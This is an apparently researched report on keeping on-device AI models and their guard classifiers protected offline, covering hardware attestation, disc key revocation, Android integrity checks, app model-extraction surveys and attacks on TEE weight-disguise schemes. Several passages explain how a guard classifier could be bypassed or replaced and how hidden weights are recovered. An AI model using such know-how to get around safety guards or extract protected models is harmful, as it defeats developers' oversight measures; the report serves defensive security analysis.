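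Attestation covers only what the hardware has measured. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a prototype for Linux games, detected tampering in all 500 controlled sessions. But it needs additional protection against code that enters memory after the game starts, and its designers didn't test it against commercial cheats. Similarly, a model could pass an attestation check when it loads, and an attacker could still change the guard's answer a minute later.

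### Keys that later discs can revoke

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, can shut out a compromised player even though a disc can't contact a server. Each player holds a set of secret device keys. Each disc carries an encrypted film and a key block, a table from which an authorised player can calculate the key it needs.

The principle is easiest to see with only eight players. Player 3 holds its own key, a key it shares with player 4, a key that players 1 to 4 share and a key that all eight share. The key block normally needs one entry, which any of the eight can open with the common key. If player 3's keys leak, new discs carry three entries instead:

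- one for the key that players 5 to 8 share
- one for the key that players 1 and 2 share
- one for player 4's own key

Each of the other seven players can open one of these entries, but player 3 can't open any. AACS uses a more compact version of this method, so the table stays short even with a huge number of players.

People defeated AACS without breaking its cipher. Programs that played films on a PC had to hold the keys in memory, so people used debuggers to look for them. By January 2007 they had found keys for individual films, and the first unprotected copies appeared online. On 13 February, someone found a processing key, an intermediate value that opened every disc released up to that point. Hobbyists found one program's device keys later that month.

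The AACS licensing body announced on 16 April that it had revoked the keys of two playback programs, PowerDVD and WinDVD. Users needed an update with new keys to watch future films. The first discs using the next key block went on sale on 22 May, but a commercial copying program could already open them on 17 May, evidently because reviewers or shops had let copies out early. The new processing key appeared in a blog comment on 23 May.

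Later versions show no steady improvement:

| Key block version | First discs | Public break | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | −5 |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | 0 |
| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | about 198 |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 |

The longer times for versions 9 and 12 may be misleading because they measure the days until hobbyists announced their success. The company behind the copying program kept its methods secret and claimed that revocation wouldn't affect those methods. If that was true, the licensing body couldn't stop the program by revoking the keys that hobbyists had published.

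Revocation worked as designed on later discs, which the old keys could not open, but it did not protect earlier ones. A disc from 2006 still carries its original key block, which the leaked key will always open, and a film already copied no longer needs a key. Revocation likewise cannot protect an encrypted model file from someone who has kept both the file and its key.

### Asking a server whether a phone is genuine

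Android apps can ask Google whether they are running on a genuine, unmodified phone. A bank might do this before it lets someone log in. Google first offered the check through a service called SafetyNet and later replaced it with Play Integrity. In simplified form, a typical request has four steps:

1. The bank's server sends the app a random number that it will use only once.
2. The app passes the number to Google's software on the phone, which gathers evidence about the device and sends it to Google.
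3. Google returns a protected verdict that includes the number.
4. The app forwards the verdict to the bank's server, which checks it and decides whether to continue.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old verdict. The last step is just as important, because if the app made the decision itself, the device's owner could change the app.

SafetyNet, Google's check on Android devices, originally relied on evidence gathered by software, so phone owners with administrator rights could hide their changes from it. In 2020, Google began to use evidence from the phone's protected hardware. This hardware holds a private attestation key, which it uses to sign a statement about whether the phone's start-up protections are still on. Software can't forge this signature without such a key.

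By early 2021, hobbyists had got around the requirement by making phones appear to lack working hardware attestation. Google's service then fell back on software evidence, as it did for older phones. EA's exception for faulty motherboards created the same kind of gap five years later. In both cases, attackers could pose as honest customers who lacked the hardware instead of having to defeat it.

Google introduced Play Integrity as SafetyNet's successor and retired SafetyNet in 2025. In December 2024, it announced that phones with Android 13 or later would need hardware-backed evidence to pass the standard device check, and the requirement became the default for all apps in May 2025. The strictest verdict also requires a security update from the past year. Phones with older versions of Android can still pass the standard check under the previous rules.

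That made leaked attestation keys more valuable. Software on a modified phone can use such a key to sign a statement that the phone is unmodified. Google publishes a list of revoked certificates, and servers that check it will reject statements signed with the corresponding keys. The attacker can then look for another leaked key. There seem to be no public data on how long a typical leaked key works before Google revokes it.

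Revoking a key can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Android's rules let manufacturers give the same attestation key to a batch of 100,000 phones, so that apps can't use the key to track individuals. If one phone in a full batch leaks the key, revoking it could make the other 99,999 fail the check until they receive a new key.

Newer phones reduce this problem by obtaining short-lived certificates from Google over the internet. Google can stop issuing them to one compromised phone without affecting the rest of its batch. Google scheduled a new root certificate (used to verify the others) for these phones from February 2026, while older phones keep their factory-installed keys. An app that accepts older phones therefore remains vulnerable to old leaked keys that Google hasn't yet found.

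### What an offline model lacks

These systems differ in how they reach the user, what secret they rely on and what their makers can withhold:

| Product | Contact with the maker | Secret on the device | What the maker can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online game | during every match | TPM key, where the game requires one | matches and accounts |
| Film disc | through new discs and player updates | device keys, exposed in PC software | later films |
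| Android banking app | whenever the bank's server asks | attestation key in protected hardware | logins and payments |
| Offline model | none while it runs | attestation key, if the phone has one | later models and online features |

A hardware secret is the only one of these that an offline model may have while it runs. But it is of limited use offline, because attestation needs someone outside the device to check the signature and withhold something if the signature is wrong.

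The live connection also lets the developer see when a repair is needed. EA observes every match, so it could see its new detections losing their effect within days. The developer of an offline guard classifier can't observe how it is used. Online game developers can also punish failed attempts, while an attacker with an offline phone faces no such penalty. A cheat maker who triggers a ban may lose an account or have to replace hardware, which Collins and colleagues note makes cheats more expensive to develop.

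A developer could recreate some of these conditions by making the model expire. Suppose the app must pass attestation every 30 days to receive a new decryption key. If the developer revokes a compromised phone and expiry dates are spread evenly, the model will keep working on that phone for 15 days on average. The phone would need a clock that its owner can't turn back, and honest users who spend a long time offline would lose access.

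Such a scheme could help keep a guard classifier in place, since someone who only bypasses the guard still needs the app to decrypt the model next month. It wouldn't stop someone who has copied the decrypted weights, because her copy needs no further keys. The developer could still withhold the next model from her phone, as AACS prevents a revoked player from decrypting later films, but that matters only if the next model is much better than hers.

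## Surveys of the models inside mobile apps

Protections only help if developers add them, so researchers have studied how often apps leave their models unprotected. They downloaded thousands of apps, searched them for machine-learning models and tried to copy or use the ones they found.

### Searching 46,753 apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They unpacked each app and searched its program libraries for words that indicate machine-learning software, such as "tensorflow". They then looked for model files by name, folder and size.

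To decide whether a model was encrypted, they measured how random its file looked. In an encrypted file, all 256 possible byte values appear about equally often. Entropy expresses this as a number:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i. A file that contains only two values, equally often, scores 1. An even mix of all 256 scores 8. Most unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99. They excluded compressed files, which also look random.

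"Mind Your Weight(s)" found models in 1,468 apps, and 602 of them (41 percent) left their models unencrypted. Anyone could take those models by unpacking the app. The study didn't count obfuscation as protection, because a model with scrambled labels still works when copied.

The 41 percent share of apps with unprotected models depends heavily on the mix of stores. On Google Play, only 47 of 178 apps encrypted their models, compared with 819 of 1,290 in the Chinese stores. Suppliers probably explain part of the difference. Many Chinese apps bought face-recognition models from SenseTime, whose software can encrypt them. More than 79 percent of the apps using SenseTime's framework had protected models, compared with around 20 percent of those using Google's TensorFlow.

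These apps date from 2020 or earlier, and most of their models processed images to track faces, read bank cards or apply photo filters. Liveness detection appeared in 872 of the apps. It checks that the camera is pointed at a real person instead of a photograph, and banks and lenders use it to stop fraud. Like a guard classifier, it may run on a phone owned by the person it checks.

### Recovering encrypted models from memory

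Sun and colleagues next tried dynamic extraction on 82 apps with encrypted models. They ran each app on their own phone and searched memory for the decrypted model, allowing up to two hours per app. They kept the method simple to see what a knowledgeable but not exceptional attacker could do.

The researchers got the model to run in 29 of the 82 apps and recovered it from 18. The paper gives this as 66 percent, but 18 out of 29 is 62 percent, and 18 out of 82 is 22 percent. Many of the other 53 apps failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of their encryption. Some loan apps, for example, wouldn't start the model without a local bank account, which a real customer would have. The researchers also favoured popular models and apps that looked easy, so these percentages don't measure the success rate for encrypted apps in general.

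Most of the recovered models were still in memory after the app had finished using them. Extra layers of encryption didn't protect the models. One lending app encrypted each model, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too, but the researchers still found readable copies. Another developer left a malware detector's model readable but encrypted its list of input features, which the researchers recovered while the app was running.

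Recovering one model often exposed many apps. The 18 recovered models also appeared, with the same protection, in other companies' products, for a total of 347 apps, or 40 percent of all the apps with encrypted models. A single liveness detector was in 81 apps. A company that buys a model from a specialist may get better encryption, but the model can be exposed through a break in another company's app.

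### The estimated loss

The same study put the cost of developing a model at $772,040:

- $725,000 for five engineers for a year
- $38,040 for storage and computing
- $9,000 for labelling 750,000 images

Salaries make up 94 percent of the total, so a model that two engineers built in three months would cost a small fraction of it. An attacker could instead save a licence fee. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use.

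Sun and colleagues say that losses could reach millions of dollars, but they concede that their analysis is subjective. They calculated what a thief might save and didn't find a company that had lost this money, but they did find signs that people take these models without paying. In 60 cases, apps from different companies shared a licence, and one licence was used by 12 companies. Developers often shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app, so a competitor could copy it without having to break the encryption.

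### Using a model through its own app

An attacker may be able to use an app's model without copying it. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (*DeMistify*, 2024) built a tool that makes an app run its own model on inputs the attacker chooses.

The DeMistify paper gives the example of a finance app that lets customers log in with their face. The app checks its licence, loads the model, converts a photograph into the right format and passes it to the model. An attacker who copied only the model file would have to decrypt it and work out the input format. DeMistify instead finds the functions in the app that start this process and calls them with the attacker's photograph. The app then carries out the remaining steps, including the licence check, which it passes because the licence is genuine.

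The researchers searched 427,471 of the most-installed free apps on Google Play as of September 2021. They selected 1,511 with working models and got correct results from 1,250 of them, or 82.73 percent. Their results varied with the protection:

| Protection | Apps | Reused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in a standard, readable format | 401 | 274 | 68% |
| Model in a custom format | 1,025 | 940 | 92% |
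| Encrypted model | 85 | 38 | 45% |
| Program names not obfuscated | 690 | 524 | 76% |
| Program names obfuscated | 821 | 726 | 88% |

The first three rows cover all 1,511 apps, and so do the last two. Reuse was probably easier in apps with custom formats or obfuscated names because many of them contain the same commercial packages, which the tool happened to handle well. Encryption may have made reuse harder, but the encrypted apps could also differ from the others in unrelated ways. The researchers examined 50 of the failures and found various causes, including limitations of the software they had built on, function inputs that DeMistify couldn't work out, and apps that contained no model. They had also assumed that common tools could unpack the apps, so the 82.73 percent figure is weak evidence about the best-defended ones.

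This kind of reuse is less useful to an attacker than having the weights, because the attacker can't fine-tune the model and needs a device that can run the app. But the attacker can send the model unlimited queries, which makes it possible to train a surrogate model. Ren and colleagues did this with a smile detector and used the surrogate to design misleading photographs. The share of these photographs that also fooled the original model rose from 11 percent with 3,000 training images to 42 percent with 24,000.

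The tool also receives the model's result before the rest of the app processes it. In 90.3 percent of the reusable apps, this result contained detailed numbers. Similarly, if an app runs a guard classifier after its chat assistant, someone who can call the assistant directly may get an answer that the guard never checks.

### iPhone apps and a test of rebuilding

The apps in both surveys ran on Android. In their 2026 survey of attacks and defences, Huang and colleagues describe a study in which Hu and colleagues extracted models from iOS apps. Hu's team used the companion Android apps as stand-ins to develop misleading inputs for the iOS versions.

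*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets owners add a watermark to a model already inside an app. The marked model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a secret pattern. If a competitor's app gives the same wrong answer, the owner has evidence of copying.

The researchers searched 63,121 apps on Google Play and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models. To add the watermark, they had to extract each model, alter it and rebuild the app. This worked for 327 apps, or 81 percent. They say the other 76 failed because some used unfamiliar decryption routines and others had anti-repackaging checks, which stop a modified app from being rebuilt or from running properly.

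The second cause, anti-repackaging, must account for nearly all of the failures. The tool extracted all 1,345 unencrypted models and 19 of the 21 encrypted ones, so failed decryption can explain only about two of the failures. In the other 74 or so apps, anti-repackaging didn't keep the models secret, but it did stop the researchers from putting an altered model back. Someone attacking a guard classifier would also want to replace it with an altered version. The test doesn't show how well these checks would resist a determined attacker, because the researchers designed their tool for app stores to use with the developers' permission.

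The study also shows that results can depend heavily on the attacker's tool. On the same 21 encrypted models, the method of Sun and colleagues succeeded with 7 and the newer one with 19. The older method often produced a model without the description of its inputs and outputs, and the newer one recovered these details by following the app as it ran. A survey may therefore fail to extract a model more because its tool is limited than because the protection is strong.

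### Which figures can be compared

Xu and colleagues published an earlier survey in 2019, which Nayan and colleagues summarise. Its definition of protection was different again:

| Study | Apps searched | Date of apps | Found | What counted as protected | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 on Google Play | 2019 or earlier | 211 models | obfuscated or encrypted | 19% of models |
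| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 in three stores | 2020 or earlier | 1,468 apps | encrypted | 59% of apps; 26% on Google Play |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 on Google Play | September 2021 | 1,511 apps | encrypted or in a custom format | 6% of apps; 2% of models |
| *THEMIS* | 63,121 on Google Play | 2025 or earlier | 403 apps | encrypted | 1.5% of models |

In DeMistify's sample, 73 percent of the apps were protected if custom formats count as protection. The survey before it reported 59 percent but didn't count custom formats, which made up nearly all the protection in DeMistify's sample, so the two figures don't show an improvement. Xu and colleagues' 19 percent may be too high because, according to Sun and colleagues, Xu's team classed any model that standard software couldn't read as encrypted.

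The 26 percent and 6 percent figures are the most comparable, because both describe apps on Google Play and use the same entropy threshold. But the difference between them doesn't show that developers gave up encryption, because one study sampled new and trending apps, the other sampled the most-installed ones, and they identified machine-learning apps differently. The 26 percent is also slightly too high. When the researchers checked 23 of the 47 apps behind it, they found that two didn't use encryption and one had no machine learning. Both studies found that most apps on Google Play left their models unencrypted.

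The 62 percent success rate is for copying encrypted weights, the 83 percent rate is for getting correct answers from an app, and the 81 percent rate is for rebuilding an app with an altered model, so the three can't be compared.

These rates show how many models were exposed on the day of the test, not how long a protection lasts, so they can't supply the mean time to break that the renewal formula needs. DeMistify took an average of 63 seconds to prepare its attack on an app, or a little over a day for all 1,511 apps one at a time. That excludes building the tool, which was most of the work, as it was with the hypervisor bypass of Denuvo. The surveys also don't report retesting any app after its developer repaired it.

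The surveys also provide little evidence about chat assistants. Huang and colleagues note that research in this area still focuses on computer vision, especially image classification. Most of the models extracted for *THEMIS* were smaller than 30 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a chat assistant. An app may download an assistant's much larger file after installation, and a survey that only unpacks the original app would miss it. In 2020, Sun and colleagues had already found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model.

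### Why developers leave models unprotected

Some developers don't know that their models can leak or haven't considered the consequences. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One hadn't realised that its model could leak, and another hadn't considered what a leak could lead to. Two knew about the risk but had no practical solution. One was waiting for better hardware support, and the other assumed that users might obtain some model data but couldn't use it in practice. The fifth, which already encrypted its models, started working on stronger protection.

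Many apps may contain little that is secret, because their developers only adapted a public model. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identified the public models behind Android apps and used them to create misleading inputs. It worked on 38 of 53 apps. Encryption could make it harder to identify which public model an app uses, but the public model itself would still be available.

None of the five vendors cited low commercial value, though it would also be a sensible reason. A company that uses a small face detector for a photo filter might lose nothing if someone copied it. The surveys don't estimate what a typical model is worth.

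Protection can also make an app slower. MMGuard, the research tool that checks a model's hash at startup, added an average of 449 milliseconds to an app's startup time, and it could protect only 37 of 43 apps automatically. A model moved into a TEE can't easily use the graphics chip, which 54 percent of the apps with models in the 2020 survey used to speed up their models.

Developers who want stronger protection may struggle to find any that works. Nayan and colleagues report that many research projects have no public code, can't be reproduced, or take too much effort to install and maintain. They ran all seven of the defences they list for protecting model files inside an app, including encryption and obfuscation. They could reproduce only three of the six they list for protecting a model in hardware while it runs. Two of the others had no public code, and they couldn't get the third to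 work. The defences that are easiest to adopt are therefore mostly those that stop protecting the model once the app has loaded it. Two years later, Huang and colleagues still found no widely adopted system that let developers run models in a TEE without building the support themselves.

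## Laboratory attacks and defences for hidden weights

Encrypting a model file protects the weights only until the app decrypts them into memory. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep weights disguised while the device computes with them. Few apps on Google Play even encrypt their models, so the evidence on these methods comes from laboratories, where one team protects a model and another tries to recover it.

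### Disguising a model with software alone

A model file for Android normally lists every layer of the network with its type, settings and weights. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) presents a tool that hides or falsifies this information. The tool removes the weights from the file and renames the layers, so that "conv2d", a common type of image-processing layer, might become "wripyx". It also adds connections and layers that have no effect on the answer. This disrupts tools that read model files automatically. It also makes the public model the developer started from harder to identify by comparing structures, though hiding the origin of a complex network takes more false connections.

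The phone still has to compute the right answer, so the function "wripyx" must receive the real weights when it runs. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that detects when this happens. Across ten protected models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin-cancer classifier from Android apps, it recovered an average of 98.76 percent of the weights, with a low of 95.10 percent. It also told real layers from dummy ones in 99.89 percent of cases. Each model took between 5 and 20 minutes.

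The same team considered a variant from MindSpore, a machine-learning platform, that changes the calculation and needs an extra input to correct it. The app has to supply that input, so an attacker can find it in the app.

DynaMO, the team's own defence, never restores the original weights. It changes the weights of one layer and makes the opposite change in another. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2 and a later one multiplies by 3. DynaMO could halve the 2 and double the 3, so that the phone multiplies by 1 and then by 6. An input of 4 still gives 24, but neither 2 nor 3 appears in memory. DynaMO picks the pairs at random, and the two layers needn't be neighbours. Pairs can also include dummy layers. Removing one of these changes the answer, so an attacker can no longer identify it by checking whether the answer stays the same without it.

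Some layers make this harder because they cap their output, often at 6. If the true value is 8, the original network passes on 6. With the weights halved, the value is 4, which stays under the cap. DynaMO then doubles it to 8 and applies the cap again to get 6. This only works if DynaMO shrinks the weights before the cap rather than enlarging them.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues report a large improvement over earlier obfuscation with negligible extra computation. But they measure success by how many original weights an attacker recovers, and she may not need the originals. If she copies the 1 and the 6 together, along with any dummy layers, her network also turns 4 into 24. DynaMO could still hinder an attacker who wants to compare the model with a public one or alter a particular layer, but it does much less against one who only wants a working copy, because everything the phone needs to produce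 the answer is still in memory she can read.

### Splitting the work between a TEE and a graphics chip

To prevent that, a defence must keep part of the calculation out of the owner's reach. A TEE can do this in principle, but its protected memory is too small for a large model. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the device has to load such a model in slices, encrypting and decrypting as it goes. Some early designs therefore protected only a few layers and left the others readable.

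Split inference tries to protect every layer without running all of them in the TEE. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), which the graphics chip does. The TEE does the lighter operations in between, such as rescaling the results. The device's owner can read the graphics chip's memory, so the TEE disguises the weights before sending them to the chip, then removes the effect of the disguise from the result.

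Suppose a single weight is 3, and the TEE doubles it to 6 before sending it to the graphics chip. The chip multiplies an input of 5 by 6 and returns 30, which the TEE halves to get the correct answer, 15. The chip never receives the real weight.

The safest disguise would add an independent random number to every weight. If X is the input, W the weight matrix and R the random one, the graphics chip returns

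X(W + R) = XW + XR,

and the TEE has to subtract XR. But computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix and an input of 768 tokens (words or parts of words), each takes about 453 million multiplications. The TEE could have computed XW itself with the same effort, so there would be no point in involving the graphics chip.

Designers therefore use disguises with a simpler structure, which the TEE can undo cheaply. Zhou and colleagues (the team behind *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, not the developers of DynaMO) found that seven published schemes rely on only four kinds. They timed how long their prototype took to undo each one for a matrix of this size:

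| Disguise | Change to the weights | Time to undo | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask (S) | adds numbers to a small fraction of the weights | 7.4 ms | NNSplitter (2023) |
| Low-rank mask (L) | adds multiples of a few secret columns to all the columns | 3.1 ms for one secret column | LoRO (2025) |
| Column permutation (Π) | shuffles the columns | 4.1 ms | TransLinkGuard (2024) |
| Column scaling (D) | multiplies each column by a secret number | 0.9 ms | SOTER (2022) |

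A low-rank mask can change every weight, as the random matrix R does. But with one secret column, correcting the result takes only about 1.2 million multiplications, less than 0.3 percent of the graphics chip's work.

A developer can also combine the disguises. Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four, in any order, has the same form:

disguised weights = (W + S + L)DΠ

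The proof merges consecutive steps. For example, two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling. Adding more rounds of the same disguises therefore produces no new kind of disguise, and an attack that works on the general form threatens every scheme built from them.

TSQP (2025) applies column scaling to quantised models. It gives the graphics chip the integers and keeps the scales in the TEE. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 3.1 and 3.9 become the integers 31 and 39. An attacker who copies only the integers can't calculate the real weights, but can see that one is about a quarter larger than the other. According to Zhou and colleagues, TSQP also trains a "dissimilar" version of the model before applying the scaling.

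### What the disguises leave visible

The ratios between weights matter because many developers start from a public model. Fine-tuning usually changes the model's weights only slightly, so each column of the private model points in nearly the same direction as its public counterpart. The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two columns, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

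Suppose the public model has the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0), and fine-tuning turned the first into (3.1, 3.9). The TEE halves this private column to (1.55, 1.95) and moves it to another position. Neither step changes the column's direction, so its cosine with (3, 4) is still 0.9996, compared with 0.62 for (1, 0), and an observer can tell which public column it came from. Keeping a quantisation scale secret doesn't help either, because (31, 39) has the same direction as (3.1, 3.9).

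The match is even clearer in a real model. Columns with 768 numbers can point in many more directions than columns with two, so the cosine between unrelated ones is usually close to zero. A sparse mask barely changes a column's direction because it changes very few of the numbers; NNSplitter changes about 0.002 percent of the weights.

A low-rank mask changes the columns' directions. If the TEE adds (2, −1) to the halved column, the result is (3.55, 0.95). Its cosine with the correct public column falls to 0.79, while its cosine with the wrong one rises to 0.97. But the TEE has to build the masks for all the columns from the same few secret columns so that it can undo them with little computation. The masks therefore share a pattern that an attacker may detect by looking at the whole matrix.

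### The cycle from ArrowMatch to Collapse

In 2025, Wang and colleagues showed that five widely used defences that rely on scaling and shuffling preserve the directions of the weights, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). The Wang group's attack, ArrowMatch, used those directions to match disguised weights with public ones, then used the model's answers to adjust the lengths.

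Wang and colleagues proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, in the same paper. It scales the columns, adds multiples of one secret column and shuffles the result. This made ArrowMatch little more effective than a black-box attack, in which the weights don't help the attacker. Mao and colleagues put its running time at about 1.5 times that of TSQP.

ArrowCloak's designers also gave a mathematical argument for its security, claiming that recovering the weights amounts to solving learning with errors (LWE), the noisy-equation problem that also underlies the theoretical obfuscators. Liu and colleagues found that this argument fails. The designers needed to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE, but they showed only that its equations can be written in a form that resembles LWE. Equations in that form can still be easy to solve, just as 15 is easy to factor even though factoring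 a 600-digit number is hard.

They also found a mistake in how the argument turns decimals into whole numbers. Multiplying every number in 2 × 3 = 6 by 1,000 gives 2,000 × 3,000 = 6,000, which is false because the left side is now 6 million. The argument lacked a step to correct for this. A preprint called MOSAIC had criticised the LWE argument shortly before, on 31 July 2026, but did not test whether anyone could break ArrowCloak in practice.

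In August 2026, Liu and colleagues tested ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio. Because every mask in ArrowCloak is a multiple of the same secret column, the attack can estimate that column and remove its effect. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched 99.92 to 100 percent of the disguised columns with their public counterparts. In the three combinations that classified text or images, the copies gave the same answer as the original for 94.39 to 99.54 percent of test inputs. Copies of two image generators were less exact, and their images differed visibly in details such as backgrounds.

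The attack took about 12 seconds on BERT, an older language model that many researchers use to classify text. It needed no outputs from the protected model and no training data. ArrowMatch had needed both the model's outputs and its exposed weights, so the newer attack requires less from the attacker, even though it works against a stronger disguise.

The attack by Liu and colleagues also worked whether or not the noise condition in the LWE argument was met. ArrowCloak's designers had tested this condition by checking whether the changes from fine-tuning resemble random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Liu and colleagues found that they did in all 73 protected layers of the BERT model but in only 1 of 48 layers of an image classifier. The attack matched all the columns in the BERT model and 99.95 percent of those in the image classifier.

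The attack does need the public model from which the developer started. When Liu and colleagues replaced the correct version of GPT-2 with an independently trained one, only 0.09 percent of the columns matched. The copy's accuracy on a task with two possible answers fell from 91.06 to 51.83 percent, hardly better than chance. A developer who trains a model from scratch and never publishes an early version would therefore be much safer from this attack. Hiding which public model was used would not help much, because an attacker could identify it by comparing candidates. On the researchers' measure of how clearly the columns match, the correct model scored 0.805 and the independent one 0.009.

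### What a stronger mask costs

ArrowCloak's designers could respond by using more secret columns. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT and also counted how much arithmetic the TEE would need to undo the mask, as a share of what it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself:

| Secret columns | Copy agrees with original | Arithmetic left to the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
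| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The task again had two possible answers, so agreement of about 50 percent means the copy is useless as it stands. It took 512 secret columns to reduce agreement to that level, and with that many the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the graphics chip. The low-rank mask then takes as much computation as the dense random mask it was meant to replace.

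Even with 512 secret columns, the attack matched 99.98 percent of the columns correctly, but it failed to produce a working copy because the mask hid too much of each column. An attacker who also had some training data might be able to improve the copy, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this here. The amount of computation is given as a count of operations, and measured times could differ between devices.

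### Collapse and its proposed repair

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues presented Collapse, an attack on the general form (W + S + L)DΠ. They tested it on NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and a combination of all four disguises. The protected models had between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters, and the tasks were to classify images or short texts. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the results were:

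| What the attacker uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original weights (white-box) | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse | 90.0–90.6%, depending on the scheme |
| Only the public model and a little task data (black-box) | 62.5% |
| The disguised weights as they are | 39.6–41.1% |

The disguises do stop an attacker who simply copies the graphics chip's memory, as the low figures in the last row show. They would do better to start from the public model. But Collapse closes 96 to 98 percent of the gap between black-box and white-box accuracy, and combining all four disguises made them barely harder to break than any one alone. TSQP, which hides only the scales of a quantised model, did no better than the others, and the copies averaged 90.5 percent.

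These accuracies come from single runs, so small differences between schemes mean little. In three further runs on one BERT model, each stage of the attack recovered at least 99 percent of its target. Zhou and colleagues tested only how each scheme transforms its weight matrices. An attacker would also have to deal with any other protections in a complete product, such as obfuscated code around the TEE.

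The largest model was about half the size of the 3-billion-parameter assistants that phones now run, and choosing a label is simpler than writing an answer. In principle, the attack doesn't depend on the model being small, since larger matrices leave even more room for distinctive directions. But nobody seems to have measured how well a stolen chat assistant would write after this kind of recovery.

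Like ArrowRevelio, Collapse relies on knowing the public model. It also uses task data amounting to at most 1 percent of the original training set, which the attacker can collect by querying the model on her own device. The black-box attacker had the same amount of data, so the comparison is fair. But an offline phone doesn't limit how many queries its owner makes, so queries alone could achieve more than 62.5 percent.

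Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the disguises on hidden weights more often can make extraction easier, contrary to the usual advice on renewal. ArrowCloak, LoRO and SOTER change their disguises from time to time so that an attacker can't collect many observations of the same one. But the weights underneath stay the same, so she can compare several disguised versions to separate what changed from what didn't. Renewal is more useful for film discs, where a new key at least protects a new film.

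Zhou and colleagues also propose a repair. In the older schemes, each disguised column comes from one original column. Their new scheme mixes several original columns into each disguised one and does the same with the rows, so no column or row keeps its original direction. With this protection, copies made by Collapse averaged 62.2 percent over nine of the ten combinations, compared with 62.4 percent for black-box attackers, so on average the disguised weights gave attackers no advantage.

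Results varied widely around this average. For a half-billion-parameter model that classified text as positive or negative, the copy reached 66.9 percent, compared with 51.2 percent for the black-box attacker. For an image classifier, the copy reached 53.4 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for the black-box attacker. The disguised weights may therefore still have helped the attack in some cases and hindered it in others, although results from single runs could also vary this much.

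Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the old attack on the new defence without adapting it. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop, but about a year later an attack that looked for a different pattern broke it.

Processing is slow even without stronger masks. In the team's prototype, one of BERT's 12 blocks took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak and 903 with the new disguise. With ArrowCloak, the graphics chip's multiplications took only about 6 milliseconds, while moving data between the TEE and the graphics chip took about 390 and restoring the results took about 461. A commercial version would probably be much faster, because the prototype ran Python inside the TEE and passed data through general-purpose connections, but speeding up the multiplications would hardly help such a design.

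### Disguising the whole calculation once

Mao and colleagues designed Amulet (published December 2025) to avoid most of this traffic. The schemes above return to the TEE after each group of multiplications to remove the disguise. In Amulet, the TEE disguises the whole model once, before anyone uses it. For each request, the TEE disguises the input, the graphics chip runs the entire network on disguised numbers, and the TEE restores only the final result. This takes two exchanges, however many layers the model has.

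Amulet masks each weight matrix by multiplying it by dense random matrices on both sides. Undoing the masks after every layer would take a lot of computation, but Amulet doesn't have to undo them until the end. The masks do complicate the steps between the multiplications. A ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero, which gives the wrong result if those numbers are random mixtures of the real ones. For these steps, Amulet expands the values into a larger matrix, shuffles and processes them there, and then shrinks the result back.

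Models protected with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones, in tests on models from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to GPT-2. Mao and colleagues report that Amulet was about 2.2 times faster than the best earlier method based on disguised weights. They also give a proof that the disguised model leaks no information about the original weights. Unlike ArrowCloak's argument, this proof doesn't depend on some problem being hard to solve.

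If Amulet's proof holds, an attacker would have no directions or shared patterns left to find. Liu and colleagues attacked only ArrowCloak, and Zhou and colleagues attacked five schemes that don't include Amulet, so neither result is evidence against it. But ArrowCloak's security argument also seemed sound until other researchers examined it closely, and a proof covers only what an attacker can see under its assumptions. Amulet doesn't try to prevent someone from training a surrogate on the model's answers, but it limits what she learns from each query because the TEE returns a label without the detailed scores.

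### Running the whole model inside a TEE

A developer who trusts no disguise can keep all the weights in the TEE. Mao and colleagues found that Amulet was 8 to 9 times faster than this approach. Combined with their other figures, this means a model running entirely in a TEE takes roughly 22 to 43 times as long as an unprotected one. An assistant that normally answers in two seconds would take about 45 to 90 seconds.

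Newer hardware reduces this penalty, but mostly in data centres. Some recent server processors have much larger protected memories, and Nvidia makes server graphics chips that can be part of the protected environment. Phones and laptops generally lack both. Huang and colleagues list TZ-LLM (2026) among the attempts to run language models in TrustZone, the TEE on Arm phones.

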